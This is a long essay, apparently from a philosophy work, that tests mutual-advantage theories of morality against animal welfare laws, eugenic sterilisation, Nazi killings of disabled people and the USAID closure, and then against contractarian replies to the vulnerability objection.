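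Tilburg University's *More animal welfare eggs lead to disparity in consumer welfare* describes research which found that a ban on battery eggs benefited richer households at the expense of poorer ones, because it removed the cheapest eggs while lowering the price of better ones. Bringing barn eggs down to the old battery-egg price would have required a subsidy of about 30 cents per ten eggs.

Enriched cages are still lawful in most of the EU. About 1.4 million people signed a petition to end caged farming, and the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 but missed that date (The Brussels Times, *EU's new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*). In November 2026, the Commission was reported to be planning a ban (Harvey, 2026, *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*). FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon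 cages* reports that, under a leaked draft, existing farms would have twelve years to convert, probably until 2040. The draft would also end the routine killing of newly hatched male chicks, which lay no eggs. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million of them a year. The Commission expects to present the plan on 9 December and may still change it. Britain has proposed ending enriched cages by January 2032 but has not yet decided.

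In 2025 about 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU's flock, were still in enriched cages. The Commission estimates that both reforms together would add 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and about half a per cent to the price in shops. Few shoppers would notice, but the farms that still use cages would have to pay for new buildings. A cost that is tiny on average can provoke strong opposition when it falls on a small, well-organised group.

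### Proposition 12 and the Supreme Court

In 2008, 63 per cent of California voters approved a measure requiring that laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves have room to turn around. It took effect in 2015, and a separate law applied the hen requirement to eggs from other states. *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017) reports that egg prices jumped and then stayed higher than they would otherwise have been. Economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk put the increase at about 33 per cent at first and 9 per cent by 2016. Ferguson notes that they also found that the law cut egg production and the number of hens in California by about 35 per cent.

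Voters then approved a stricter law, Proposition 12, in 2018, again with 63 per cent in favour, according to Tidgren's *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*. It bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept where they cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and of pork from those pigs' offspring. The law applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all of its pork.

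Pork producers sued, arguing that California was unconstitutionally burdening trade among the states. They alleged costs as high as $348 million, according to the legal reporter Amy Howe. The producers lost by five votes to four in the US Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The majority agreed that a state may regulate what its shops sell if it doesn't favour its own businesses, but disagreed about why the producers' claim of a burden on trade failed. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought no court could weigh producers' costs against the "moral and health interests" of Californians, so voters had to decide. Two more justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters thought they had, and wanted a lower court to weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

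Nobody on the Court held that pigs had a claim of their own. A forum post, *The implications of the US Supreme Court upholding Prop 12*, points out that the interests Gorsuch mentioned were almost certainly those of human residents. On Gorsuch's reasoning, the law can protect pigs because Californians care about them. Nussbaum similarly objected that Scanlon's trustees would protect people like Sesha without basing that protection on a claim of their own.

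Proposition 12 is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the size of the vote suggests, because most of the cost of converting farms falls on people who could not vote on it. But Californians also pay more for pork. Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that industry groups cite a university study that found prices of the covered products rose nearly 20 per cent, a figure critics call overstated.

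In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would stop states from applying such rules to farms in other states. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the Senate's agriculture committee advanced its own version in September without that provision, though senators could still add it. Senators quoted in The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* now argue that repealing Proposition 12 would harm farmers who invested to comply with it. Those farmers' interests may help keep the law in place, but they can't explain why voters approved it.

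### Britain's Sentience Act

Two hundred years after Scarlett's joke about lobsters, Parliament passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which applies to all vertebrates other than humans, to cephalopods such as octopuses and squid, and to decapods such as crabs and lobsters. The government added cephalopods and decapods after the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues reviewed more than 300 scientific studies. They found very strong evidence that octopuses are sentient, meaning that they can have feelings such as pain, and strong evidence that crabs are.

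The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to the effects of their policies on animals, but it does not ban anything. Ministers must reply to Parliament within three months, but they don't have to change the policy. When the government added crabs and octopuses to the animals covered, it assured the fishing and restaurant trades that this would not affect their existing practices. In December 2025 the government's animal welfare strategy for England described boiling these animals alive as unacceptable and promised guidance.

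Octopuses have no allies among farmers or owners, and few people have met one, so their inclusion in the Act is hard to explain except as a response to evidence that they can suffer. The Act is therefore good evidence of concern, but because including octopuses required almost no sacrifice, it is almost no evidence that people are willing to make one.

### Explanations from human interest

Kant held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it makes them cruel to one another. If that is why the laws exist, their purpose is to protect people. MPs also used this argument. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard, one feared that such cruelty would "brutalize the minds of the mass". The preamble to the 1835 Act mentions the "Demoralization of the People", along with the suffering of animals and the danger that badly driven cattle posed to life and property.

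This explains the ban on baiting pits well, because crowds went there to enjoy the violence. It is a poor explanation of the cage laws, since hardly anyone sees the inside of a battery shed and farmers install cages to save money, not to indulge a taste for cruelty. Martin does not fit it very well either. The radical MP Joseph Hume complained in a debate recorded in Hansard that Martin sympathised with oxen, dogs and cats but had voted to retain flogging in the army.

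The early laws may also have let the rich discipline the poor. William Windham, who helped to defeat a similar bill in 1809, mocked it as a measure for "harassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders". His charge had some basis, since inspectors and volunteers watched the streets and markets, where drovers and coachmen worked, while neither the 1822 nor the 1835 Act stopped gentlemen from hunting foxes. Class prejudice can explain who ended up in court. But if Parliament mainly wanted to suppress the pastimes of the poor, Martin's Act was an odd first choice, because bull-baiting continued for some years afterwards (Kean, 2022, *Martin's Act agreed July 1822*). The rich also benefited from hard driving. The MP who complained about interfering gentlemen in 1825 had been a passenger in the coach. Nor does class prejudice explain the cage laws, which restrict farm businesses.

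Hansard reports that Martin gave MPs a third reason in the 1825 debate, which was that animals deserved protection as their owners' property, if not for their own sake. An owner might well want the law to punish a hired driver who ruined a valuable horse. But Martin's Act applied to "any person", including the owner, and in closed stables as well as busy streets. The 1835 rules on feeding worn-out horses protected animals worth little more than their hides. Modern cage laws go against owners' interests, since owners would give up cages without a law if cages were bad for business.

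Preventing disease is a more plausible explanation for the recent laws. KRDO's *Supreme Court upholds California's anti-animal cruelty law for pork* reports that supporters of Proposition 12 argued it would reduce disease from crowding. Opponents replied that existing farms were better at preventing contamination, and the main American veterinary association calls the law's requirements "not scientifically based". Even if the supporters were right, health could explain only some of these laws' requirements. A hen doesn't need a nest or a perch to lay a safe egg, and farmers originally liked cages partly because cages kept birds away from their droppings. Sparing male chicks would protect nobody's health, since hatcheries otherwise kill them within a day or so of hatching.

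Someone who thinks morality is mutual advantage could combine all four explanations to account for a fair amount of animal law, especially from the nineteenth century. They would still not explain the laws on nests, chicks and octopuses. If politicians supported these measures to win votes, the voters' concern still needs explaining, as the Dissenters' concern about the slave trade did.

### What voters support and what shoppers buy

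Large majorities have voted for animal welfare laws, twice in California and once in Massachusetts, where nearly 80 per cent of voters approved a similar law in 2016. But Caputo (2023) found that the largest group of American egg buyers, 55 per cent, chooses mainly by price and does not distinguish between caged and cage-free eggs. The buyers in that study also preferred subsidies or compulsory labels to rules about housing, so support for laws like California's may be weaker in the country as a whole.

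One explanation is that voters can support the hens without expecting their own vote to make them worse off, because a single vote almost never decides the result. If so, the votes show much less concern than they seem to.

But a person who cared about hens could also sensibly vote for a law and keep buying caged eggs until it passed. Suppose a household eats 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays, and cage-free eggs cost 10 cents more each. Switching alone would cost the household $30 a year and get one hen out of a cage, while a law that binds everyone would get millions out for the same $30 per household. Like the husbands in Doepke and Tertilt's model, shoppers can agree among themselves to something that benefits outsiders.

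A shopper who switches alone may also pay more than if a law made everyone switch. Lusk, in *The Price of Happy Hens*, reports that between 2004 and 2008 American shops charged on average 86 per cent more for cage-free eggs and 142 per cent more for organic ones. California's 2015 rules had raised egg prices by only about 9 per cent after about a year, though farmers could meet them by using larger cages rather than going cage-free.

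The Californian votes give some reason to take voters' concern for animals seriously. By 2018 Californians had paid higher egg prices for nearly four years, and they approved a stricter law by about the same margin as before. Many may not have connected the prices with the earlier vote, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop supporting such laws as soon as they have to pay for them.

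Shops can also phase out caged eggs without a vote. Ferguson notes that by 2020 almost all laying hens in Scandinavia, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands were in cage-free systems, although most of these countries had no formal ban on enriched cages. Companies that have promised to stop using caged eggs have on average completed 79 per cent of the transition, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. A supermarket that stocks only cage-free eggs affects its customers much as a law would, because they all pay a little more without having to choose.

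### The scale of farming

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals each year, or about ten for every human being, according to figures from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. Around nine in ten are chickens, nearly all raised for meat. The total excludes fish and the male chicks that hatcheries kill.

The best-known laws do not cover most of these animals. Neither the EU's cage directive nor Proposition 12 applies to chickens raised for meat. The 1958 US federal law on humane slaughter requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs insensible to pain before killing them, but the government does not apply it to poultry, which account for well over 90% of the land animals killed in the country.

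People do care about animals, but they usually don't act on that concern when it would require a large sacrifice. Legislators banned baiting pits, which most of them never visited, and voters accepted more expensive eggs and pork. But no country has given up farming animals for meat because of what it does to them, although under Nussbaum's theory each of those animals has a claim to a decent life. Even modest reforms come slowly when they threaten an industry's investments. If the Commission's draft becomes law unchanged, European farmers will have had about forty years from the 1999 directive to stop caging hens altogether.

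## Groups left out and protections withdrawn

Writers who cite the growth of the moral circle usually choose groups that eventually won protection. One clear case can refute the claim that people are moral only for advantage, but a list of successes can't show how often powerful people protect the powerless or how long they keep doing so.

A mutual-advantage theorist would predict that when protection becomes burdensome, or its supporters lose influence, the people with the least to offer or threaten will lose it first and those with powerful friends will keep it longest. Critics of the theory would expect much the same, because they agree that weak people are the easiest to exploit, so cases that fit this prediction do little to decide between the two views. The theory is easier to test by what it rules out. If advantage explains how people behave, the strong should not sacrifice a great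 deal merely to harm the weak, and they should not spare people whom they could abandon without losing anything.

### Sterilisation after *Buck v. Bell*

In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise inmates whom officials considered hereditarily "feeble-minded". Officials chose Carrie Buck, who was 18, as the test case. Her foster parents had committed her after she became pregnant, and she said their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already in the same institution, and witnesses claimed that Carrie's baby was abnormal too. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" in his opinion for the US Supreme Court, which upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

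The evidence against Buck was very poor. She had done adequately at school, and her daughter later made the honour roll. Buck's lawyer, a former director of the institution, called no witnesses.

American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws during the twentieth century, about a third of them in California. Supporters argued that sterilised inmates could safely leave and earn their own living, which would save taxpayers the cost of keeping them. This fits the theorist's prediction well, because the public expected to gain and the people harmed were poor, confined and often without a lawyer of their own choosing.

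Convicts did somewhat better. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) the Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders, partly because it covered a man who had stolen chickens but exempted embezzlers. Inmates of the state penitentiary had raised money for lawyers to fight the law, which people in Buck's position could hardly have done. The Court left *Buck v. Bell* standing, and North Carolina went on sterilising people into the 1970s. Black women made up a growing share of those sterilised there.

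The theory has more trouble explaining why the practice ended. People with intellectual disabilities had gained little power of their own by the time most states stopped. Geneticists had discredited the eugenic claims, and civil rights lawyers had taken up some of the victims' cases, but the lawyers had little to gain from clients who could not pay them.

### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

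In the autumn of 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Officials running the programme, which historians call Aktion T4, sent institutions a form for recording each patient's diagnosis, how well the patient worked and whether relatives visited. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff gassed just over 70,000 people at six killing centres. Historians who examined the surviving files found that patients who could do useful work were much more likely to live. One of the programme's statisticians calculated that the killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

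Few policies seem to have followed bargaining power more closely. The officials valued patients for their labour and wanted to know which ones had families who might cause trouble.

Many families did complain, and on 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings as murder in a sermon. People copied the sermon and passed it around Germany, and British aircraft dropped it as a leaflet. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen, but others feared losing the support of Catholics during the war, and Hitler left him alone. The police arrested less prominent people for circulating the sermon. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings.

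Galen took a serious risk for people who could never repay him. But he also appealed to his listeners' self-interest, warning that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. The protest carried weight because the regime needed the protesters. Historians disagree about how much it achieved, since the programme had already killed roughly as many people as planned. The killing of disabled children never stopped, and doctors and nurses went on killing adults less visibly, with drugs and starvation. Estimates of the death toll by 1945 range from about 200,000 to 300,000.

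The Nazi persecution of the Jews fits the theorist's prediction much less well. Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933, including scientists, doctors, employers and veterans of the First World War, and the country lost a great deal by driving them out. During the Second World War the regime murdered Jewish workers even when it was desperately short of labour. In the earlier worked example, no strong party would kill a worker who produced more than he cost. Mutual advantage can explain why the victims were defenceless, but it can't explain why the regime acted on its hatred when doing so caused it such losses.

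### The closing of USAID

Foreigners who depend on a rich country's aid are in a weak position because they can't vote there. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed much of America's humanitarian and development aid from 1961. On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration suspended foreign aid, apart from emergency food and military aid, and in March it announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. The agency formally closed on 1 July. The administration argued that USAID had misspent billions and had "little to show since the end of the Cold War", according to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025).

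USAID partly served American interests by favouring countries of strategic importance and promoting American trade, and it cost the average taxpayer only about 18 cents a day. But a good deal of its money went to people with HIV, malaria or too little food, who had almost nothing to offer the United States.

Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, made the best-known estimate of how many deaths closing USAID would cause. They used data from 133 countries for 2001 to 2021 and a statistical model that compares each country mainly with itself in other years. After they adjusted for income, sanitation, health spending and other factors, death rates were 15 per cent lower when a country received at least $7.10 per person a year from USAID than when it received less than $1.97. Death rates from HIV/AIDS were 65 per cent lower.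 From these results they calculated that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths. Assuming an 83 per cent funding cut in 2025 and no funding from 2026, they projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

Aaron Brown, who teaches at New York University, called the claim "patently absurd". According to The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges ‘patently absurd’ claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, he said that the study credited USAID with the whole fall in global mortality and left out five inconvenient years. Neither charge seems right as it stands. The 92 million deaths are 7 per cent of all deaths in those countries over the period, and the main model has 2,793 observations, one for each of 133 countries in each of 21 years. The researchers adjusted separately for crisis periods such as 2008–09 and 2020–21, which may be what Brown had in mind.

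A related but more serious objection is that, unless the model adjusts for every year, its estimate of aid's effect may include improvements that were happening everywhere. Between 2001 and 2021, average USAID funding per person roughly doubled while deaths among young children fell by half. Cavalcanti and colleagues list adjustments for only a few crisis periods in their methods but later refer to an adjustment for each year, so it isn't clear which they used. They report that the results held when they changed the time adjustments. They also found no significant link between aid and deaths from injuries, which is reassuring, but medical progress unrelated to aid wouldn't have reduced those deaths much either.

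A critic in the online discussion *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* also complains that the researchers gave little thought to cause and effect when they chose their other adjustments. If aid saves lives partly by increasing health spending, for example, then adjusting for that spending would hide part of aid's effect and make the estimate too low.

The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, used a simpler method, multiplying the money cut by the lives saved per dollar. It assumed that health aid saves one life for every $3,457 and humanitarian aid one for every $17,837. On those assumptions, the fall in actual spending in 2025 implies between 500,000 and 1 million deaths, and the fall in new commitments implies 670,000 to 1.6 million a year. These figures don't account for extra spending by other governments, and the think tank says any estimate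 remains "guesswork" without data from the clinics and camps. Brooke Nichols of Boston University put the deaths from cuts to USAID's health programmes at more than 787,000, according to Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*.

Other donors were also cutting aid. Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* reports a projection of 9.4 million deaths by 2030 from cuts around the world, while Collins (2026), in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, reports 23 million. The economist Lee Crawfurd told CNN that the precise numbers should be treated with caution but that people will probably "die in large numbers". His assessment seems fair. Of the figures for USAID alone, the projection of 14 million is the least reliable because it assumes that all funding ends, but in December 2025 Congress looked likely to keep most health and humanitarian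 money.

A mutual-advantage theorist can explain much of this. The people who lost most could not vote in the United States, while the exemption for military aid protected governments with something to offer in return. In GBH's *A year after USAID cuts* (2026), Fatema Sumar of Harvard said that donors now judge aid by domestic politics and "a very transactional foreign policy".

But the administration kept some aid for people who had little power to resist the cuts. It exempted emergency food from the start, and Asterisk's *Forecast Series* notes that some funding returned after an outcry. By the end of 2025 the global health account had lost only $500 million of its $10 billion budget, though clinics still ran out of medicines because so many contracts had ended. Pressure from Americans who cared about the recipients apparently secured what the recipients could not have forced themselves,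 but it was not enough to save the agency.

### Gods, ancestors and the dead

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the idea of an expanding circle depends on ignoring everything that has left it. Greeks and Romans thought gods, sacred places and ancestors had claims on them and spent heavily to meet those claims, which few people in the modern West do. Gwern adds that laws and customs on infanticide, abortion and torture have gone back and forth over the centuries, and suggests the term "shifting circle" instead.

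Someone who stops believing in a being has not necessarily stopped caring about it. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and so became better informed but no kinder. One test is to ask what people would do if the belief came back. Someone convinced that Apollo existed and was angry would probably make sacrifices to him. Gwern replies that this reasoning makes the thesis impossible to refute, since its defenders can call every expansion moral progress and dismiss every exclusion as a correction of fact.

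He is right that the same rule must apply in both directions. When the British government added octopuses to its Sentience Act, it was applying an existing concern about pain to new evidence, so the concern may not have grown. The neglect of the gods is also not evidence of indifference to the powerless, because their worshippers thought they were extremely powerful. Much ancient sacrifice was openly an exchange of offerings for hoped-for rain or victory. A mutual-advantage theorist would predict that people stop making such offerings when they no longer expect anything in return.

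The dead are a harder case, since nobody doubts that they lived and had wishes. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its chaplains would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten of them. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers for him a year. Many of its fellows don't believe in purgatory, so they may think more prayers wouldn't help him. But the college kept his endowment, and he can't reclaim it. English law also limits how long a dead person's instructions can control property, even though nobody has learned anything new about what the dead wanted, so this looks more like a real loss of concern. Most ordinary wills still bind the living, but that may not reflect concern for the dead, because people who want their own wills carried out have a reason to uphold the practice.

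Self-interest can also influence what people believe about the facts. The officials who testified against Carrie Buck may have sincerely thought her feeble-minded, but they were defending a policy that would save their state money, and they didn't look hard for evidence that they were wrong. A powerful group can therefore stop protecting people without deciding that those people don't matter.

The problem of belief doesn't arise in Gwern's discussion of prisons, because nobody doubts that prisoners exist or can suffer. He cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and notes that prison rape is a common subject of jokes.

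### Who comes last in people's concern

Psychologists have found a similar lack of sympathy for wrongdoers. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked Americans to place 30 items (people, animals, plants and natural places) in one of four zones. The zones ranged from an inner circle, which carries a personal duty of care, to a region outside moral concern. Each placement scored from 3 for the inner circle down to 0 for the outside region, so totals could run from 0 to 90. The 117 participants in the first study averaged 44.

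Family and friends came first in moral concern, followed by the person's own group, revered people, stigmatised people and members of other groups. Intelligent animals came next, then natural environments, simpler animals and plants. Villains came last. This order has more to do with closeness and blame than with bargaining power, since a murderer can do far more harm than a tree but ranks below it. A mutual-advantage theorist could accept the low rank of wrongdoers, because they broke the rules first. But the theory gives no reason to care about trees beyond their uses, or to care more about trees than about strangers' enemies.

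A high score might not reflect a willingness to make sacrifices, so Crimston and colleagues asked about that too. In one study, 289 people imagined being able to save a group from a dictator by dying in its place. The eight groups ranged from people in their home town to ants and coral reefs. People with higher scores were more willing to die for them, even after the researchers controlled for empathy, moral values and other traits, but the relationship was modest and the sacrifice was imaginary.

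Concern also varies with social conditions. *Moral expansiveness around the world*, which covers 36 countries, found smaller moral circles where people trusted others less and perceived more inequality. Measured income inequality was not linked to the size of moral circles. These results are correlations, but they suggest that concern for outsiders may weaken when people feel their own society is breaking down.

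*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of children, mostly aged five to ten, and found that moral concern often narrows with age. Many philosophers and psychologists have assumed that it widens as children grow up and learn to reason. In one of the studies, children in five countries heard about a child who was hurt or hungry and judged whether a bystander had to help. Young children in every country thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents did. In India and Japan, most older children still included friends and strangers, and in Uganda older children did so even more than younger ones.

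Children and adults differed more over animals. American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults saved one person rather than a hundred dogs.

Marshall and colleagues suggest that older children may have picked up narrower norms from adults, or may have begun to understand that helping one person uses up resources that others need. The second explanation would partly suit a mutual-advantage theorist, since it implies that concern is widest among people who haven't yet considered what helping uses up. But learning that help uses up resources doesn't make concern depend on getting something in return, and the Ugandan results show that concern needn't shrink with age. The children were also judging what other people should do, without having to give anything up themselves. When researchers have asked children to give away their own stickers, older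 children have tended to give more to strangers than younger ones, though studies of children's behavior have had conflicting results.

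## How mutual-advantage theorists include people who cannot contribute

Mutual-advantage theorists know that their theory seems to leave out people like Sesha and Timothy W., and they call this the vulnerability objection. Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who has tried to answer it, counts people as vulnerable if they cannot add to the gains from cooperation by their own efforts. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that few people are vulnerable in this absolute sense. Self-interested people care whether including someone leaves them better or worse off, so a person who produces a little but needs much more is in the same position as one who produces nothing. Someone too weak to harm others is also at a disadvantage, because they have no reason to give her anything in return for not harming them.

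Theorists have tried several ways to include people who cannot contribute. These attempts save the theory only if protection for such people follows from what the stronger parties gain. If it follows instead from sympathy or fairness that the theorist assumed at the start, the resulting morality may be better, but the theorist has accepted the critics' point that morality needs something besides mutual advantage.

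### Insurance

Anyone can have a stroke or a car accident, so a self-interested worker has a reason to join a scheme that will support her if she does. Before Britain had a welfare state, some groups of workers held a collection whenever one of them was too ill or injured to work. The economist Robert Sugden uses this practice as his model of mutual aid (Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*).

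Temporary weakness is easy to cover in this way. Everyone is defenceless while asleep, yet Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, observes that very few societies think sleeping people lose their claims to justice. Insurance can also cover someone who becomes permanently disabled at forty. The healthy members might want to stop paying once she can neither work nor retaliate, but few people would join a scheme that allowed this. Van Schoelandt adds that justice includes making insurers pay what they have promised.

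However, the price of insurance depends on the risk. Suppose care for some condition costs £50,000 a year and each member of a scheme has a one in a thousand chance of needing it in any year. A fair premium is £50 a year. Someone born with the condition is certain to need the care, so her fair premium is £50,000, and she gains nothing by buying insurance instead of paying for the care directly.

Couples could insure children they have not yet conceived against disability, which would have covered Sesha. But they would do so because they expected to love the child, and Gauthier's bargainers take no interest in anyone else. A version of Rawls's veil that hid people's disabilities would give everyone a reason to insure, but theorists use such a veil to make the choice impartial. The insurance argument also doesn't extend to animals such as hens, because nobody is at risk of becoming one.

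Insurance against losing the ability to contribute is consistent with mutual advantage because it requires no concern for others. For the same reason, it covers only people who were once able to contribute.

### Affection

Most people love someone who cannot repay them. If a man cares about his daughter, anyone who wants his cooperation has a reason to leave her alone, and he has a reason to insist on rules that protect her. The contractarian philosophers Jan Narveson and Christopher Morris both base the position of beings outside the agreement on the interests of those inside it. According to Cohen's *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008), Narveson allows animals at most an indirect status, mainly as property. On that view, a stranger who poisons a dog wrongs its owner. Morris allows beings outside the agreement a "secondary" moral standing, which they have because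 people with full standing care about them.

This kind of protection covers only people whom someone cares about. Eriksson notes that most disabled children have parents who love them, but the parents may die first, and not everyone has a friend or partner to take their place. Vanderschraaf also rejects the argument, because it makes justice favor those whom somebody happens to love. By contrast, the American schooling law of 1975 also covered disabled children without parents.

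A related suggestion is that disabled people repay others with love. Eriksson replies that this would make a person's food and shelter depend on how loved she can make her carer feel, and that a carer could mistreat her without losing anything. Other theorists have looked for a contribution that everyone can make. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed trust, which benefits the whole society, but people who are not disabled can also trust one another, and Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would be worth the cost of care. Obeying the law is another candidate, but others will not give much in return for the obedience of someone who could not do damage even if she tried. Sisson and DeNicolo count leaving other people in peace as a contribution, but on their account it does not earn a share of resources, and someone who cannot feed herself needs more than to be left alone.

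Gauthier excluded affection from the bargain partly because he saw that people can exploit it. Suppose that two neighbours, a man and a woman, would each have to give up 5 units a year to keep a disabled orphan alive, and only the woman loves the child. The man can refuse to contribute, knowing that she will give all 10 rather than let the child die. Her affection protects the child but leaves her with a worse deal than the man.

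Other contractarians, including Morris and Peter Vallentyne, have argued against Gauthier's restriction. Without it, the bargainers' love for others can count, but it is hard to see on what grounds a theorist could then exclude their hatred, since admitting only kindly feelings means selecting them on moral grounds. If the strong can give a group standing by caring about it, they can presumably also bargain for rules that harm a group they detest. Van Schoelandt notes that Michael Moehler, another contractarian, explicitly allows for envy, hate and other antisocial desires.

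### Standing that the contractors grant

Cohen thinks contractarians can offer animals more than Narveson does. He argues that the people making the agreement can adopt norms that give some animals moral standing, so that people owe certain treatment to the animals themselves. He builds on Morris's distinction between primary standing, which requires an ability to agree to mutual restraint, and secondary standing, which does not. An owner who starves a dog with secondary standing wrongs the dog, whereas if the dog were only property, he would wrong nobody except perhaps neighbours upset by its starvation. Cohen thinks infants can have standing on the same basis.

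Nussbaum objected that with trustees, Sesha would count only because some contributor cared about her. Cohen's account answers half of this objection, because people owe the duty to the dog itself. But the dog has this claim only because enough of the contractors want it to. Cohen accepts that if an animal's advocates have too little bargaining power, the other contractors have no reason to agree to protect it.

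Suppose dog lovers would give up 2 units for a rule against dog-fighting, but the people who enjoy the fights would want 5 to accept it. There will be no rule. If the dog lovers come to care more or grow in number, and would give up 6, the rule will be adopted, although the amount the dogs suffer in the fights has not changed.

Cohen also expects the contractors to give human welfare more weight than animal welfare, and he accepts that the norms can change when the contractors or their circumstances change. Some animals may get no direct protection. His example is the Gila monster, a venomous lizard whose saliva contains compounds useful in treating diabetes. People might forbid needlessly destroying it for the sake of the medicine, without owing anything to the lizard itself.

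Cohen adds that on some versions of contractarianism, no treatment of an animal counts as mistreatment until the contractors have agreed on a norm against it. This fits badly with the usual argument of moral reformers, that the rules should change because the powerful are already wronging someone. Wesley, for example, thought slaveholding unjust in 1774, when most people with the power to end it did not care enough to do so.

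Cohen shows that a contractarian can hold that people owe something to a dog or a baby. But the contractors have no reason to agree to this obligation unless they already care about the dog or the baby, so the theory is assuming concern for others.

### Vanderschraaf's providers and recipients

Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to include the vulnerable without relying on anyone's affection for them. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, he argues that the objection depends on an assumption he calls the contribution requirement: only people who can and do contribute to the gains from cooperation have a claim to share them. He thinks mutual-advantage theorists can drop this assumption.

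*Strategic Justice* (2019) describes rules of justice as conventions that solve problems in which people's interests partly conflict. Everyone who contributes does better under the rules than if nobody kept them. Each person also expects the others to treat her well if she complies and to stop if she does not, so someone who could contribute but refuses will get nothing. But a profoundly disabled person neither contributes nor refuses, so these conditions leave open what she gets.

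Vanderschraaf uses a game with many rounds to show that self-interested people could share with someone who cannot contribute. Eriksson explains the game in detail. People meet in random pairs, and in each round one person may be the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can reject a low offer and destroy the good, which gives the provider a reason to be fair. An inactive recipient has to take whatever the provider leaves her. Most people change roles from round to round, but some may be inactive all their lives.

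Inactive people cannot retaliate, so they are safe only if others punish those who cheat them. In Vanderschraaf's game, a provider becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent person, whether or not that person could have retaliated. From then on, other providers give him nothing when he is a recipient, and active recipients reject his offers when he is a provider, however generous the offers are. A provider who cheats an inactive person therefore loses out in later dealings with active people. Those who are always inactive can't become guilty, because they never provide.

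If everyone follows these rules, people who are sometimes providers and sometimes inactive do better than they would if providers shared only with active recipients. Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky person who meets only inactive recipients when she provides. She still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time.

That figure makes sense if the first half of the good is worth more to people than the second, as the first half of a loaf is to someone hungry. Suppose that half the good is worth √½, or about 0.71, of the whole. The unlucky person gains 0.71 in each round when she is inactive and gives up 0.29 in each round when she provides. If she is inactive in a share *p* of the rounds, sharing benefits her when 0.71*p* > 0.29(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.29.

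Eriksson objects that this compares the wrong options. Healthy people do better by sharing with all inactive people than with none, but they would do better still by sharing only with those who will recover, because the same goods would then go to fewer people. This option requires people to be able to tell a lifelong disability from a passing illness, and they usually can.

### A worked illustration

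An invented numerical example, much simpler than Vanderschraaf's game, illustrates the problem. Each provider gains 4 a round from cooperating with the other providers, and helping the vulnerable reduces that gain by 1. A provider who refuses to help keeps the full 4 in that round, but the others then exclude him and he gets 0 in every later round. After each round, there is a probability *d* of another.

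A provider who always helps can expect

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

whereas one who refuses gets 4 in total. Helping is therefore stable if 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4, which means that *d* must be at least 1/4. The table compares both with the total for a provider in a society where nobody helps and nobody punishes him for it.

| Chance of another round | Always helps | Refuses where others help | Lives where nobody helps |
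|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.44 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 4 | 40 |

When the chance of another round is 0.9, a provider in the helping society would lose heavily if he alone refused to help, so the vulnerable can rely on him. But a society in which nobody helps the vulnerable is also stable, and it gives each provider a payoff of 4 a round instead of 3. Providers in both societies do better than they would without cooperation. Mutual advantage therefore permits including the vulnerable but does not require it, and self-interested providers given the choice would prefer the society that leaves them out.

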